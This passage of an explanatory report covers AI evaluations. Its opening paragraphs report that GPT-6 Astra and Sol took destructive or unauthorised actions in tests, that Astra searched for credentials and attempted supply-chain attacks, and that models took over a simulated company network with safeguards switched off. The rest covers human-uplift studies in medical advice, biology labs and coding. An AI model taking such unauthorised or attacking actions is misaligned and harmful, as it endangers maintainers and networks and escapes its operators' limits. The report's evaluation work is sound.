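OpenAI's own tests put Astra and Sol in the opposite order, with Astra significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that one of these simulations recorded 34 serious violations for Astra over 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. Yet Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. Both orders can be right, because Astra may be more careful in ordinary office work but more willing to attack when a hard hacking task leaves it no easy route. OpenAI's result is more relevant to a company that uses Astra for spreadsheets, and UK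 AISI's is more relevant to one that uses it to test network security.

Switching off the safeguards is the right choice when testing ability, because a classifier that blocks an attack would hide whether the model could have carried it out. UK AISI switched them off again in a test published in December 2026, in which agents had to take over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted weakness. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's results support a success rate of at least 78% in that setting, with 95% confidence.

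The setting was easier than a real network in several ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's caveats, including that no security team was watching and that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal services from the start. The reported attack time also depends on which run is chosen. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report, gives 5 hours 18 minutes and $50, presumably for the fastest run.

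OpenAI replied, according to TRT Haber, that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter safeguards. This is a claim about how often members of the public could get such an attack out of the model, and it doesn't change the finding about the model's ability. To check the claim, testers would have to attack the released version with its safeguards on and count how often they succeed. Someone who stole the model's weights could run it without OpenAI's classifiers, so the result with the safeguards off would be the relevant one for that case.

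## Do a model's own scores predict what people achieve with it?

Most tests give a model a complete question and grade its answer. In ordinary use, a person decides what to ask, what to leave out and how much of the answer to believe. The person is therefore part of the evaluation setting, just as a scaffold is, and a score measured without a person may not carry over to ordinary use.

Researchers usually want to know the uplift, which is how much better people do with a model than without it. Suppose a model alone answers 90% of questions correctly, people using the model answer 50%, and people using a search engine answer 45%. The uplift is the difference between the two groups of people, which is five percentage points. Researchers can't calculate it from the model's own 90%, however accurately they measure that score.

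### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured all three quantities with 1,298 UK adults. Each participant worked through up to two of ten everyday medical scenarios. For each one, they chose the service they thought it called for, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Three groups chatted with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly search engines and the National Health Service website. Doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions.

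When researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right service in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right service in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right service about as often as these people did, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a rate of at most about 48%.

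To find out where the information was lost, Bean and colleagues also checked whether the model had named a relevant condition during the conversation:

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

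The first drop, of 18 to 32 points, happened because participants often didn't give the models all the important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that was incomplete in this way, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

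The second drop happened because participants included the model's correct suggestions in their final answers at most about half the time. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of the suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were right, so they chose only slightly better than someone picking from the suggestions at random would have.

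The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it named any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that named more would have had more chances to be right.

### Exams and simulated patients

Medical exams don't test the first of these steps, because the exam question already contains the relevant facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors normally gather those facts by taking the patient's history. It cites a classic study in which doctors read the referral letter, took the history and made a diagnosis that matched the final one for 66 of 80 new patients. A benchmark that supplies the facts therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis.

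Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions as their scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing-exam questions. The models usually reached the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass. But their scores were largely unrelated to how well people using them did on the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

The researchers also replaced the participants with simulated ones. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three models and answer the same two questions. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right service in 57.3%, better than the real participants on both questions. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right service or all ten chose a wrong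 one.

The simulation also did not show which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients were ten points better at choosing a service in one scenario than in another, real participants were only two or three points better on average. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. These estimates are rough because each model had only ten scenarios, and a moderate relationship could have been missed. The simulation did reproduce part of the loss, with a success rate of 60.7% compared with the models' own 94.9%, but a developer who relied on it would still have expected almost twice the real success rate.

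All three models date from 2024. A newer one might ask better follow-up questions or make its main recommendation clearer, which would address both drops. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a study of a newer product, ChatGPT Health, which recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suited to home care. That study used written cases instead of human users, and *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the format of a test contributes to such failures. The ChatGPT Health figures therefore don't show whether people now do better with a chatbot than without one.

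### Novices in a biology laboratory

In medicine, the worry is that a good score will overstate the benefit to patients, while biosecurity researchers worry that a model with good scores could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help with safe laboratory tasks. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. All could search the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

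The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large benefit. If the models had doubled the odds of success, about 12% of people with models would have finished the sequence, and the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%.

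They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. It estimates that access to AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices complete a task without AI, that means 28% would complete it with AI, though anything from 15% to 52% would fit the data. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is 85.5%. People with AI also got further through the tasks. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and a larger share of people with AI than without it completed 21 of them.

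Models of the same generation raised novices' scores much more on written tests. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems to solve on a computer, some with a limit of several hours. Overall accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with models. (The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but the 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5.) The first two rows below come from this study and the last two from the laboratory trial:

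| Task | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Core laboratory sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on both tests. The experts scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier result in which the leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the virology test. Someone who saw only these scores might have expected novices with AI to do well in the laboratory too.

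The two studies had different participants, and only ten people took the written tests, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of moving from a computer to a laboratory. But there are good reasons to expect a gap. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask and may miss a wrong answer. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching, and both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

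Whether later models would help more depends on why the novices failed. When participants had to assemble DNA, the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, and a more accurate model could fix those errors. But better text may do little for someone who can't keep a cell culture sterile. The trial doesn't show which kind of problem held people back more, though both probably mattered.

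Users may also become more skilled. Participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to the models. But participants who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone might not have helped.

The trial therefore neither confirms nor rules out uplift from later models. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to novices using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, especially if someone adds specialised tools. The trial is better evidence against precise predictions from benchmark scores. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with AI and 12% of those without would complete the core sequence. Both predictions were far too high, but the 2.25-fold benefit they implied remains possible.

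### Code that passes tests and code that people accept

In software, a person often decides whether to use what the model produced. SWE-bench Verified counts a solution as correct if it passes automatic tests, but in a real project, maintainers also review each proposed change. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in the benchmark to review 296 solutions by five AI models. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

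They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score on average, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. At the average gap, a model with a benchmark score of 60% would have an adjusted acceptance rate of about 36%, and maintainers would accept about 25% of its solutions as submitted. The 25% matters to a team that wants to merge code without further work, while the 36% is more useful for comparing the model with human programmers.

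Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. Others were for errors the tests had missed, where the code broke something else or didn't fix the original problem. The reasons also varied between models, and GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. Two models with the same benchmark score could therefore differ in how much of their code people accept.

The adjustment is imperfect. Maintainers may have recognised some of the old human solutions, which would raise the 68% and exaggerate the gap, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects better prompting or feedback to fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study was Claude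 Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for later models.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

A team can gain from code that needs revision if revising it takes less time than writing it. But in a randomised experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

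METR repeated the experiment later that year with newer tools. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. These are likely the tasks where AI saves the most time, so the experiment probably underestimates the benefit.

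To avoid asking people to give up AI, a researcher at METR tried to estimate the savings from records of ordinary work. The data were 5,305 transcripts that seven METR staff members produced with Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, the researcher calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

The time with AI is the total length of the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. For the time without AI, GPT-5 read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce the successful parts. If someone typed messages in three such periods, half an hour in total, and GPT-5 estimated five hours, the factor would be 10.

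The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The researcher calls them soft upper bounds and believes the true gain in productivity is much lower, mainly because people use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the rest of their work leaves no transcript. In the researcher's example, someone spends four hours coding with AI at a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings. The day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the factor for the whole day is 2.5.

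AI also changes which tasks people choose to do. In a sample of eight pieces of work by one staff member, work that person wouldn't otherwise have done made up about 47% of the estimated time the sample would have taken without AI. Saving ten hours on a tool that nobody would have built by hand is worth less than saving ten hours on necessary work.

*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) therefore distinguishes uplift on the tasks people did before AI, on the tasks they do with it, and in the value of their work. Suppose the person with the meetings also split the day equally between coding and meetings before AI. With AI, that old day's work would take five hours instead of eight (one of coding and four of meetings), so the uplift on old tasks is 1.6. The uplift on the new day's tasks is 2.5. In the paper's model, the gain in value lies between the two.

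Measurement errors probably inflate the factor further. The researcher checked GPT-5's estimates against only 34 human ones, and most of GPT-5's were higher, though on average within a factor of two to three. The ten-minute periods also leave out time people spent reading the model's code without typing. When several staff members estimated their own savings, they all gave figures lower than the calculated one.

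The late-2025 experiment's factor of about 1.2, which corresponds to the returning developers' 18%, is therefore probably too low, and the transcript study's factors are probably too high. The true value doesn't necessarily lie between 1.2 and 13, though, because the two studies covered different people and tasks. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers, who estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how unreliable such estimates had been before.

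Epoch AI applied a version of the transcript method to the code that 41 core contributors added to OpenAI's public Codex repository. A panel of three models estimated that, in the second quarter of 2025, 2% of the contributors' working days produced code that would have taken an engineer at least 24 hours without AI. A year later the share was 8%. The 2% represents only two days, but the share was no higher than 1% in the next two quarters, so the later increase is unlikely to be chance. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

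### When people get more than the model alone

People using a model sometimes score as well as the model alone, or better. On one of the biology tests, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 41.3% and the models alone averaged 41.1%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The second result is weak evidence because it rests on only 18 questions and some participants had found questions from the exam online.

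Elsewhere, novices using models often scored lower than the models alone. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the novices scored 25.3%, compared with 49.2% for the models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Deferring more would suit a novice whose model is usually right, but not one whose model keeps recommending the wrong reagents.

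Hong and colleagues argue that domain experts can ask a model more precise questions and reject its bad suggestions, though their trial didn't include any experts. Expertise doesn't guarantee a gain, however. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors using a model were only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

Skill in using AI may matter as much as knowledge of the subject. The METR staff member with the highest time savings factor averaged more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. A test of one agent on one task wouldn't measure the benefit of running several at once, and neither would a trial with people who had never worked that way. For the same reason, a small uplift among novices doesn't set an upper bound on what skilled adversaries could achieve with the same model.
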